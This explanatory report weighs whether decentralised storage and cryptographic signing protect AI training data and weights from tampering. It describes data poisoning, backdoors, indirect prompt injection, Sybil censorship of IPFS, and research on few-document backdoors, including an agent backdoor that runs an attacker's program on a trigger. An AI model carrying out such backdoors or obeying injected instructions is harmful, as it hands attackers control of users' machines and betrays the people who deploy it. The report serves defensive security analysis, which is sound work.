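# Decentralised Data and Cryptographic Protection of AI Systems Against Tampering

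## What tampering with an AI system means, and the case for decentralised data

Tampering with an AI system means changing its data, weights, training process or outputs without authorisation. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, which determine how it responds to any input. An attacker may instead aim to disrupt the system by stopping or degrading training or service, for example by making data unavailable. AI systems are vulnerable to both tampering and disruption because few developers make everything that goes into them. They copy text and images from the web, obtain records from institutions, rent computers from other companies, and often start from a model someone else trained.

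One proposed defence is to decentralise the data supply, so that many independent parties hold or provide the data and no single party controls access to all of it. Advocates usually combine this with cryptography, so that anyone can check whether a file has changed and who issued it. They argue that an attacker would then have to break into many places instead of one, and would find it harder to go unnoticed. How far this is true depends on what the attacker wants and at what stage of the model's lifecycle they gain access.

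### Where an attacker can get in

A model that helps doctors with diagnoses might use patient records from four hospitals and medical text that a developer adds from the public web. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, uses the same kind of hospital coalition as an example. It surveys what blockchains and cryptography can do for AI and what AI can do for them.

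Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in the data from which a model learns. An outsider can do this by editing a web page shortly before the developer copies it for training. A data supplier can do it more easily, because the developer already expects its records. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces the earliest known case to 2006, when researchers misled a system that wrote detection rules for computer worms. In 2008 another group disrupted a spam filter by adding training emails that were labelled as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter then rejected more legitimate mail.

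A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker might add training records in which an odd phrase in the notes always appears with a harmless diagnosis. To trigger the backdoor, someone must later put that phrase into a real patient's notes. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor poisoning is the only kind of attack in the literature that needs control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

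The hospitals may prefer to keep their records on their own systems and train the model through federated learning, in which participants send only model updates to a coordinator. A dishonest participant can then send a doctored update without falsifying any records. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning because the attacker manipulates the model's parameters directly. They also use the term for malicious code that a supplier hides in a ready-made model. The training software is also vulnerable, because someone who can alter an open-source library or the random number generator can affect every model that depends on it.

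After training, the weights are a file, and whoever stores the file can swap it for another. A host, meaning a company that runs the model on its own machines, can also serve a cheaper or altered version under the old name. The doctor sees only the answers. (Trusted hardware can produce a signed statement of which code is running, known as an attestation, and this bears on exactly that problem.)

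The last opportunity for tampering comes while the model is in use. Many systems look up documents when a question arrives and add them to the model's input, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. An outsider who can edit one of those documents can hide instructions in it, and the model may follow them even though its weights and training data are unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues list this attack, indirect prompt injection, as a way both to make a system unavailable and to corrupt its behaviour.

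An insider can work at any of these points, whether at a hospital, the developer or the host. Insiders are a problem for every scheme that relies on checking credentials, because their credentials are valid.

### Available, unaltered, authentic, true

People in the field say that data have "integrity" and mean several different things by it. Four properties need separating:

- The data are available: the developer can obtain them when needed.
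- The data are unaltered: they match, bit for bit, what someone recorded at an earlier moment.
- The data come from the stated source.
- The data are true, or at least harmless to learn from.

Suppose a doctor at one of the hospitals records that a patient tolerates penicillin when the patient is allergic to it. The hospital signs the record, five institutions keep copies, and a year later the developer downloads one. The download succeeds, the copy matches the original bit for bit, and the signature shows that the hospital issued it. But the record is still false, and the model is trained on it. These checks would give the same results whether the doctor was careless or had been paid to falsify the record.

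Allen and colleagues make the same point about software that tries to tell human writing from machine writing. If the software misjudges a text and someone stores the result on a blockchain, "the blockchain preserves that error permanently". They add that a genuine source can carry bad content even when the transfer works correctly. For example, a social media platform can deliver, unaltered, a post that a user wrote to mislead an AI system.

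A training set can also be harmful even when every label in it is correct. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker cannot control the labels because an outside process assigns them. The attacker instead makes small changes to the examples, which together push the model towards the behaviour the attacker wants.

Writers use "integrity" in two senses. Allen and colleagues use it to mean that nobody has tampered with a computation or a message. Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* defines it much more broadly, to also include accuracy, completeness and a trustworthy source. A reader who confuses the two senses will take proof that a file is unaltered as evidence that it is correct.

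Cryptography and machine learning also differ in what designers can prove. According to Vassilev and colleagues, designers can often prove that cryptography is secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms, and most defences are used because they have seemed to work. In their account of poisoning defences, the developer first removes suspicious examples and may then secure the remaining set against change. A developer who secures the set without cleaning it also preserves any poisoned examples.

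### The tools in plain words

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file's contents. Changing one comma produces a different hash, and with a sound formula nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The developer can therefore record a dataset's hash today, recompute it next year and compare the two. The comparison won't reveal tampering if an attacker replaces both the dataset and the recorded hash.

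To sign a file digitally, the hospital uses a private key that it keeps secret, and it publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but that person could have stolen the key.

A blockchain is a shared append-only record kept by many computers that agree on its contents. Allen and colleagues compare it to a public bulletin board with two guarantees: all readers see the same finalised entries, and any valid entry submitted eventually appears. The second guarantee is meant to hold even if some of the computers' operators want to keep the entry out. In practice, Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while some other chains have had several.

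Two features limit what blockchains can do for AI. Entries are public unless the designers add further cryptography, so patient records cannot be stored there unencrypted. Storage and calculation are also expensive because every validating computer repeats every operation. Projects therefore tend to put a hash on the chain and store the data elsewhere. The hash can outlast the data by decades, and Allen and colleagues note that users often cannot access the data.

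A smart contract is a program that a blockchain's computers run, enforcing its result on the shared record. For example, a contract could hold a deposit from each data supplier and pay the supplier when a file with the agreed hash arrives. A contract can use only what is already on the chain, so it needs an oracle, a service that brings in outside data with evidence of where they came from.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants. Accounts are easy to open on most online services, and blockchains let people create them without registration or identification. A thousand data suppliers on a network may therefore have only three owners. Many blockchains respond by tying influence to the money each account has at stake, so that empty accounts have little influence. However, this gives richer participants more influence and does not show that two accounts belong to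 different people.

### The argument for spreading the data

In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, an August 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Davi Ottenheimer argue for decentralised architectures because these remove "vulnerable central authorities". They want signatures that make the origin of data traceable, distributed storage that can survive any single failure, and several input channels that can be checked against one another. One of their examples is Solid, Tim Berners-Lee's protocol, which lets people keep their data in personal stores and decide who may use it.

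Schneier and Ottenheimer do not lay their argument out as a chain of premises. Reconstructed from their essay and from the survey by Allen and colleagues, it seems to need four:

1. An attacker has to compromise more parties than before.
2. Defenders can detect tampering.
3. Having detected it, they can exclude or punish whoever is responsible.
4. The protective layer (keys, shared records, contracts, special hardware) is not itself cheaper to attack than the data it protects.

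If all four hold, tampering and disruption cost more. Each of them can fail.

Allen and colleagues support the claim about numbers, writing that an adversary must compromise many entities to take over a highly decentralised system, which is "typically harder to orchestrate than a focused attack on one entity". This does not always hold, because ten storage providers that rent space from the same cloud company can fail together, as can ten that run the same faulty software. The survey also repeats the complaint that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only. The difficulty of an attack also depends on its aim, since withholding a record requires stopping every party that holds a copy, while poisoning a model may require only one supplier.

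The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, asks developers to document measures such as signatures or checksums, on the grounds that these can prevent attackers from manipulating weights or datasets. This is reasonable for files that were sound when the checksum was taken, but it doesn't help if the data was already corrupted, as with the penicillin entry. Inspecting the finished model catches only some attacks. Vassilev and colleagues observe that poisoning that lowers overall accuracy usually shows up in routine performance figures, but a backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger. Allen and colleagues report that no generally effective method exists for finding backdoors, even with full access to the weights.

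Punishment works only if an offender cannot return under a new name, so Sybil attacks threaten this assumption as much as the one about participant numbers. A deposit helps if it is larger than what the attacker stands to gain. Punishment may also come too late, because expelling a supplier after training leaves the influence of its records in the model's weights.

Schneier and Ottenheimer concede that modern AI is already distributed over a vast collection of libraries, frameworks and services, which creates a large attack surface. This weakens the case for their own proposal, because the protective layer's ledger and contracts add to that surface. A public record also lets attackers study the same material that defenders check for tampering. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* recommends keeping models confidential because some attacks depend on knowing their details.

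Only the premise about numbers requires many parties. A single company can hash and sign its own files, and it can remove a bad supplier by cancelling the contract. Evidence that signatures work is therefore weak evidence for decentralisation, and signatures and decentralisation need separate tests.

The essay by Schneier and Ottenheimer does not offer such a test. It ends with a list of ten integrity failures, six of which involved no attacker, including the Ariane 5 explosion and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. The SolarWinds attack fits their worry best. Russian hackers got into the company's process for packaging its software, reached 18,000 customers, including nine US federal agencies, and stayed undetected for 14 months. This shows how much access an attacker can gain by compromising a single supplier. The example does not show whether a decentralised arrangement would have stopped the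 hackers or just given them more ways to get in.

Schneier and Ottenheimer write that the tools for building systems with integrity already exist. Allen and colleagues agree that several blockchain tools could make AI outcomes less susceptible to tampering, but they conclude that AI and crypto are "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration" and that mainstream AI has yet to really adopt decentralised governance and infrastructure. Their survey had industry funding, and Juels is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, whose business includes oracles. Those interests would be more likely to encourage enthusiasm, which makes the survey's caution easier to believe.

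The announcement of the survey, the University of Bern's *Crypto x AI, AI x CRYPTO*, identifies the main gap as a shortage of quantitative comparisons showing whether decentralisation improves results such as costs to AI providers and users. Those are the costs of running a system, but the attacker's costs, on which the four premises depend, are no better known. Allen and colleagues expect that accepting data only from authenticated sources would make poisoning harder, but they call this an intuition and list how to measure it as an open research question.

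## Whether many data suppliers are harder to cut off than one

An attacker can disrupt an AI system without falsifying anything, by preventing the developer from fetching the hospital records or the weights when they are needed. Decentralisation ought to help most against such attacks, since the developer can use any surviving copy. The evidence is also unusually good, because researchers have spent years measuring and attacking one large decentralised storage network, the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS).

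### How many parties an attacker has to stop

The simplest protection is replication, which means keeping several full copies of the data. If five institutions each hold a copy, an attacker has to stop all five. This takes five times the storage of a single copy, which is a lot for large training sets.

Erasure coding gives more protection for less storage. The developer turns the file into n shares, each 1/k the size of the file, and any k of them are enough to rebuild it. For k = 2, the two halves of the file can be treated as two numbers that define a straight line. Each share is a point on that line, and any two points are enough to recover the line. Larger values of k work the same way with more complicated curves. To prevent recovery, an attacker has to remove n − k + 1 shares, because removing fewer leaves at least k. If any four of ten shares can rebuild the file, the attacker has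 to remove seven, and the ten shares together take up only 2.5 times the space of the original.

If each share is unavailable with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance that nobody can rebuild the file is:

P(loss) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = n − k + 1 to i = n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i shares fail. For n = 10, k = 4 and p = 0.1, the terms for seven, eight, nine and ten missing shares add up to about 9.1 in a million. Five full copies would give 10 in a million but use twice the storage.

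The result depends heavily on p. ProbeLab's *IPFS Topology*, a monitoring page for the network, counts a server as "online" if it is up at least 80% of the time. A server that is up exactly 80% of the time has p = 0.2, and ten such servers would give a risk of about 860 in a million, about 95 times higher.

Independence matters even more. Suppose one cloud provider holds eight of the ten shares and has a 10% chance of failing. If it fails, only two shares are left, and the developer needs four. The risk is now at least 10%, about 11,000 times what the formula gave, although there are still ten shares and perhaps ten different account holders. The 10% is only for illustration, and a large cloud company may well fail less often by accident. But an attacker could target that company deliberately, and disabling it would be enough to leave the developer with too few shares. The developer can withstand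 the loss of any single company if none holds more than n − k shares, which is six in this example.

Spreading data across suppliers makes disruption harder only if their holdings overlap. If the four hospitals each hold *different* records and training needs all of them, then k = n = 4 and an attacker has to stop only one hospital. At a 10% failure chance each, at least one hospital is unavailable 34% of the time, so the coalition is easier to disrupt than a single hospital that holds everything.

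### How IPFS and Filecoin find a file

An ordinary web address says where a file is. In content-addressed storage, the address is computed from the file itself, so it stays the same wherever copies are. On IPFS this works as follows:

1. The publisher's software cuts the file into chunks, hashes each one, and combines the hashes into a single content identifier.
2. The file stays on the publisher's machine. The software sends out only a provider record, which says that this machine has the content with this identifier. The record goes to the 20 nodes whose own identifiers are numerically closest to the content identifier. The nodes that keep such records form a shared directory, known as a distributed hash table.
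3. A downloader's software first asks the nodes it is already connected to, usually a few hundred. If none has the file, it searches the directory, asking each node for others closer to the identifier, until it reaches one that holds a record.
4. The software connects to the provider, downloads the file and recomputes the hash. An altered file fails this check.

Records expire after 48 hours in current versions, so providers have to keep resending them.

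These steps don't create a lasting second copy. A node that downloads a file normally offers it to others for a day or two. After that, a copy remains only if someone decides to keep it, often by paying a "pinning" service. The value of n therefore depends on how many users decide to keep a copy.

Filecoin, a related network, pays for storage. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives its storage nodes as an example of hardware that independent operators contribute in return for tokens. An operator puts up a deposit, agrees to keep a file for a set period and regularly submits cryptographic proofs that it still has the data. It loses money if it stops submitting them. This gives operators a reason to keep files that nobody else wants, but an operator can prove that it has a file and still refuse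 to send it.

Filecoin also has its own bottleneck. Protocol Labs, the company that created IPFS, introduced index servers to locate Filecoin content quickly, and *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System* (Sridhar, Ascigil and colleagues, 2023) describes these servers as fully centralised and a possible single point of failure. Results for one network may not hold for another, since *Degrees of Decentralized Freedom* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found significant differences between IPFS, Filecoin, Swarm and Storj in how they route and keep data and reward those who store it.

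### Who runs the nodes

In the first large count, *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022) found fewer than 2.3% of nodes in commercial clouds, which looked reassuring, but more than half of the internet addresses in the study belonged to five networks. *The Cloud Strikes Back* (Balduf, Keizer and colleagues, 2023) found almost 80% of the directory servers in clouds, with the top three companies hosting 51.9%.

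Balduf and colleagues attribute the gap to how nodes are counted. If researchers count every internet address seen during a study, a home computer whose address changes daily counts as thirty machines after a month, while a cloud server with a fixed address counts as one. Balduf and colleagues instead counted each node once per snapshot and averaged over 101 snapshots. This better estimates what an attacker would face on a given day.

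Concentration seems to have grown since. Shi, Cheng and colleagues, in *Centralization in the Decentralized Web* (2025), logged IPFS traffic from March 2021 to August 2024. The share of cloud nodes rose from 50.02% to 87.33%. At the start, about 20% of the nodes hosted some 80% of the content, and by the end about 5% did.

The network's core has also shrunk. In *An Alternative to Crawlers*, Ramirez, Díaz-Aranda and colleagues (2026) crawled the network 360 times in April 2026 and could reach and fully query an average of 8,166 servers. The comparable figure from Balduf and colleagues in spring 2023 was about 18,000.

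A high cloud share would matter less if each file had many hosts. Balduf and colleagues found that nearly 95% of content had at least one provider in a cloud, but some of those files have other hosts too, so that figure alone doesn't show how much would vanish if a cloud failed. The number of copies is more worrying. *Studying the workload of a fully decentralized Web3 system* (2022) reported that almost 70% of the items on the network had at most two providers. Shi and colleagues checked whether supposed hosts had the files, repeating unanswered queries every four hours for a week, and found that only 2.71% of files had more than five copies.

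An attacker therefore has to stop only one or two parties to cut off most files on IPFS. An AI developer who published a dataset there and did nothing else would have one copy on one machine, as on an ordinary website.

### Hiding a file without touching it

Many copies do not help if nobody can find them. Sridhar and colleagues tested an attack that makes content impossible to find on the live network, using only random content they had published themselves. The attack exploits the rule that provider records go to the 20 nodes nearest the content identifier. A node's identifier is the hash of a key that its owner generates, so an attacker can generate keys until enough of their hashes are closer to the content identifier than any honest node's identifier. The attacker then runs Sybil nodes, which pose as independent participants, under those identifiers. The publisher's software sends its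 records to these nodes, which discard them.

With 45 Sybil nodes, all on one rented machine, the attack succeeded with 99% probability. Finding the 45 identifiers took less than 12 seconds for a simulated network of 30,000 nodes, and the work grows in proportion to the network's size, so the smaller network of 2026 should make it easier still. If the file was already in the directory, the attack took full effect only after 48 hours, when the last honest records had expired. The machine cost $0.16 an hour. The formula in the paper therefore gives $7.68 for the waiting period plus $0.16 for every hour afterwards, or about $123 to hide one file for a month. (The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of $4.)

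Adding copies would not have made this attack harder, because a hundred hosts would all send their records to the same 20 places. A lookup that never reaches an honest record finds none of the hosts, so the attacker does not have to stop n − k + 1 of them.

The 99% figure counts failed directory lookups, and a download can still succeed when the lookup fails. The software queries its neighbours before the directory, and this works better for files with many copies. In tests by Shi and colleagues with 1,000 files at each level of replication, neighbours had the file 73% of the time when there was one copy and 95% when there were twenty. A popular dataset would therefore be harder to hide than the freshly published files in the experiment. A downloader who already knows a host's address can also skip the lookup.

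Sridhar and colleagues also proposed a defence. Honest identifiers are spread evenly, so an unusual crowd of nodes around one file is a sign of attack. Their test for such crowding missed 0.81% of attacks and raised a false alarm in 4.4% of normal cases. After an alarm, the publisher's software sends its records to every node in the region that should contain 20 honest nodes, including any Sybil nodes. The honest nodes still receive the records because the attacker cannot remove them. With this defence, the share of downloaders who found the attacked file rose from 0.44% to 100%.

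This defence did not hold for long. In *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT*, De Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat (2025) placed their Sybil nodes so that the crowding stayed below the alarm threshold. The nodes also returned false records instead of staying silent. A search stops after ten provider records, so a downloader could stop before finding a real one. The attack blocked about 80% of lookups against the earlier defence, and it hid content completely on what was then the latest version of Kubo, the main IPFS software. The paper proposes a new defence that always publishes to the whole region instead of waiting for an alarm. They report that, combined with other measures, it stops both kinds of attack. Because the previous defence failed, that result needs testing by people who are trying to break it.

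An attacker can also target the connections between nodes. In *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System*, Matter and Tran (2025) collected 3,000 pieces of content that many nodes were requesting in July 2025. Most had hosts in fewer than five of the internet's more than 77,000 separately run networks. They then simulated a hostile network operator that drops traffic passing through its equipment and announces false routes to attract more.

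Such an operator could hide only 0.5% to 8% of the content from everyone, but for more than three quarters of the content, it could block over 57% of the nodes that might request it. Matter and Tran estimate that an attacker can set up a network for a few thousand dollars, but they simulated only the 100 best-connected networks, so their results don't show what a newcomer could achieve. More copies help against this attack. When they simulated nodes across IPFS storing one another's content, the share of blocked nodes fell to about 20%.

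The one real case in their paper did not require any of this. During the 2017 Catalan referendum, a voting app used IPFS to get around blocks on its other download sources. The Spanish government then blocked the web address of a gateway, a website that fetches IPFS files for people who do not run the software. This cut off people who relied on that gateway, though anyone running the software could still have reached the files.

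### Central hubs and private copies

Many AI developers get datasets and weights from a central hub such as Hugging Face. A hub can keep several copies in different data centres, which protects against broken disks and local power cuts. But one operator controls all the copies, so an intruder with enough access, a court order or a business failure could make everything on the hub unavailable at once, even if the operator uses erasure coding.

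A hub has an advantage over an open network because it runs its own directory. Strangers cannot take over a file's entry by generating keys, so the $123 attack has no direct equivalent. Someone who wants to hide a model on a hub has to break in, pressure the operator or overload the service. Whether that costs more depends on how well the company defends itself, and cannot be determined from the IPFS experiments.

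Developers can also protect themselves without joining a public network. A developer who downloads the weights once and keeps them with their hash no longer depends on the hub for that version. Several organisations that know one another, such as the four hospitals, can hold copies or shares under contract and keep a list of who has what. Because the membership is fixed, Sybil nodes have no open directory to join, and the members can deliberately choose different cloud companies. This arrangement is decentralised in the way that protects against disruption, but it lacks the openness that many advocates want.

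### When the data need to be withdrawn

A system that attackers cannot stop is also hard for its own operators to stop. One of the hospitals may discover that the penicillin entry is false, or a developer may find a backdoor in weights that are already on hundreds of machines. On IPFS, correcting a file produces a new identifier, and the old identifier keeps working for as long as anyone hosts the old version. The extra copies that protect against censorship therefore also make the old version harder to remove. Matter and Tran list the blocking of malicious or abusive material among the possible motives for their attack, but the network has no way to distinguish that motive from any other. Allen and colleagues warn that AI agents combined with decentralisation and cryptocurrency could become "unstoppable".

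The usual reply is to build in an emergency key, whose holder can pause a smart contract, revoke a dataset or direct users to a corrected version. IPFS already lets publishers do something similar by giving out a name based on their public key instead of a content identifier. They can later point that name to a newer file, and software that follows the name then gets the correction.

This works only for people whose software checks the name or the revocation notice. Someone who saved the old identifier, or the file itself, is unaffected. The key also brings back the central authority that decentralisation was supposed to remove. Anyone who steals the key can withdraw good data or point everyone to a tampered version, and a government can order its owner to use it.

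Splitting the key among several people reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and the arithmetic is the same as for shares of a file. If any three of five holders can order a recall, an attacker must steal three keys to order a false one or stop three holders to prevent a real one. Requiring all five makes a false recall much harder, but then one unreachable or bribed holder can keep the poisoned data in circulation.

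## Whether many data suppliers are harder to corrupt than one

Adding suppliers does not protect training data from poisoning in the way that keeping extra copies of a file protects against losing access to it. The developer usually pools everything the suppliers send and trains one model on all of it, so every supplier has some influence on the model, and an attacker may need to corrupt only one supplier.

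### One bad source among many

Suppose 100 suppliers contribute data, and an attacker has a 1% chance of breaching each of them, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay secure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one breach is therefore:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With a single supplier the chance would be 1%, and with a thousand it would be above 99.9%.

Independence between suppliers helps against disruption, but it makes it much more likely that an attacker will corrupt at least one of them. If all 100 suppliers ran the same software and always failed together, the chance of a breach would be only 1%, but the attacker would then control all the data. Independence makes such a total breach much less likely.

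The calculation also assumes that the attacker tries every supplier and that all are equally well defended. A real attacker would look for the weakest one. If anyone may contribute, the attacker can sign up as a supplier instead of breaching one.

Whether this trade is worth making depends on how much harm a small breach can do. One of 100 equal suppliers holds 1% of the data. If poisoning required a large share of the training set, say a tenth, that 1% would be harmless, and adding honest suppliers would dilute the poison further. But if poisoning requires only a fixed number of documents, whatever the dataset's size, adding honest suppliers does not weaken the attack.

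### How poison gets into web data

Developers who train on the open web already have a decentralised data supply, and attackers can influence it cheaply. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do so. Both are now partly historical, but each exploits an assumption that designers of a new data network could easily repeat.

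Carlini and colleagues' split-view attack targets datasets that are lists of addresses. LAION-400M, for example, contains about 400 million image addresses with captions. The images stay on the websites that published them, spread over some 5.6 million domains. Users download the images from those sites and assume that each address still leads to what the dataset's maintainers saw there. But domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them and put a different image at the old address. They calculated that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

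Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but new ones were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, and some domains had expired during that time.

Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains from each dataset, recorded who sent requests to them, and answered every request with an error message so that no one's data was poisoned. They counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it, to test whether so few images would matter. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of cases. When the aim was to make an image filter treat a harmless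 picture as obscene, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

Their other attack, frontrunning, targets datasets built from periodic snapshots of pages anyone can edit. Wikipedia made its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through the articles in a fixed order. An attacker could predict when the software would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and edit it just beforehand. Wikipedia's volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, and developers assume they will do so before it reaches a training set, but the snapshot would keep the attacker's edit permanently even if a volunteer reverted it soon afterwards.

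About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From this and the timing errors, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot, and a median of 8.2% for the other languages they examined. They made no edits to check this, and they expected bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below those figures. But the attacker would need to edit only a much smaller share of articles.

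After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets added hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still had no hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem. Hashes would not help there, because the snapshot itself contains the bad edit. Carlini and colleagues instead suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day while trusted moderators correct it. In their data, editors had reverted about half of the bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day.

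They looked for signs that anyone had used the split-view attack on two of the datasets and found none. They noted that the simplest defence would be to put all the images in one central collection, but cost, privacy and copyright usually prevent this. The datasets were vulnerable to this attack because their data was spread over millions of sites.

Attackers may be able to poison training data by posting on public discussion pages, without buying a domain or timing an edit. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied these pages, where anyone can add text to someone else's website, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Developers filter web text heavily before training, so a planted comment may never reach the model. Graf and colleagues built a method to estimate how much planted text survives crawling and filtering, and concluded that poisoning through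 such pages is feasible. This matters for schemes that vet suppliers, because a reputable site can pass on a stranger's text without being hacked.

The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin articles, is often cited as a real example of such poisoning. Chatbots have repeated some of its claims, but they may have found them by searching the web. The operator can fix that by excluding the sites from search, though this would not remove claims the model learned in training. An answer that links to a Pravda site is evidence of retrieval but shows little about training. To check whether a model learned the claims in training, a tester has to turn search off and ideally compare the model with one trained before the articles appeared.

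### How many poisoned documents it takes

Until 2025, most researchers described poisoning in percentages. If an attacker needs to control 0.1% of the training data, poisoning becomes harder as developers train on more text, so the largest models would be the safest. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers do need a fixed percentage. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic.

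The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text.

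The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write normally until it encountered the trigger, then produce gibberish. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the larger amount of clean text.

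Producing gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so they also tested other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though the share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%.

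The results were much the same in fine-tuning, the further training on a smaller set of examples that turns a raw model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. In a version of the German experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. But the number did depend on the training settings. With 1,000 examples in total, changing how strongly the model adjusted to each one raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

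Adding suppliers can make a decentralised data supply easier to corrupt if the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays the same as the dataset grows. Suppose 100 suppliers each provide 10,000 documents, and an attack requires 250 poisoned ones. An attacker who controls one supplier needs to alter only 2.5% of its files. If another 900 suppliers join, the attacker still needs 250 documents but has ten times as many suppliers to target.

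Later work supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters, though the figure of 250 does not apply to other behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) describes attempts to plant hidden tool calls, in which a model secretly operates another program, by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model. Across 161 runs, the number of poisoned examples predicted success, but their share of the data did not. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. Using too many could also expose the attack, because the model was liable to misbehave without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

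In *ToxScreen* (2026), which covers models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, size alone explains little of the variation in attack success, which is another reason not to extrapolate a smooth trend to larger systems. A backdoor that made models give slanted opinions took hold at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion. Another, which made models misclassify text, worked at most sizes, including 70 billion, but succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, even though that model was among the easiest to make comply with harmful requests.

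*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the original result, in which 250 documents made a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish, does not prove that the same number could teach a frontier model to steal data.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

After pretraining, the long first stage on web text, developers fine-tune a model and give it safety training before release. These later stages might remove whatever an attacker planted earlier, and Souly and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The German backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. They also ran a small imitation of safety training, in which the models learned to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia the rate fell almost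 to zero.

This test favoured the defender, who already knew that unwanted German was the problem. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted cannot choose examples to counter it. Souly and colleagues say they did not show whether backdoors persist through realistic safety training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since run a more realistic test. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of web text and poisoned only that stage. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer, in three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on people's preferences between safer and less safe answers, and practice on tasks that software could check. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's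 server, which would in practice give the attacker control of the user's machine.

They compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request without the attacker doing anything.

With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the backdoor survived all three clean stages. After those stages, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing such a path. The rate for single attempts was 50.9%. The rare characters worked much less well as a trigger, at 10.5% over 32 attempts and 1.8% for single attempts. Success rose with model size for both triggers.

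The style of the poisoned documents mattered as much as the trigger. Hu and colleagues wrote some documents as sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, and others as prose that stated the rule, for instance in a note about a software update. The prose version achieved the 92.7%, while the sample conversations achieved 3.2%. This makes defence harder, because an ordinary technical note is harder to filter out than a conversation containing a suspicious command. Routine testing would not have revealed the backdoor, because the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

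These experiments used far more poison than the 250-document result, which is the main reason not to read them as a larger version of it. Here, 0.1% corresponds to about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the backdoor responded to the rare characters in only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts each, and they ran that test only once. They did not try so few documents with the file-path trigger, which had been far more effective. So far, there is evidence that a few hundred documents can plant a crude behaviour and that a dangerous one can survive later training, but no experiment here used a few hundred documents to plant a dangerous behaviour that survived later training.

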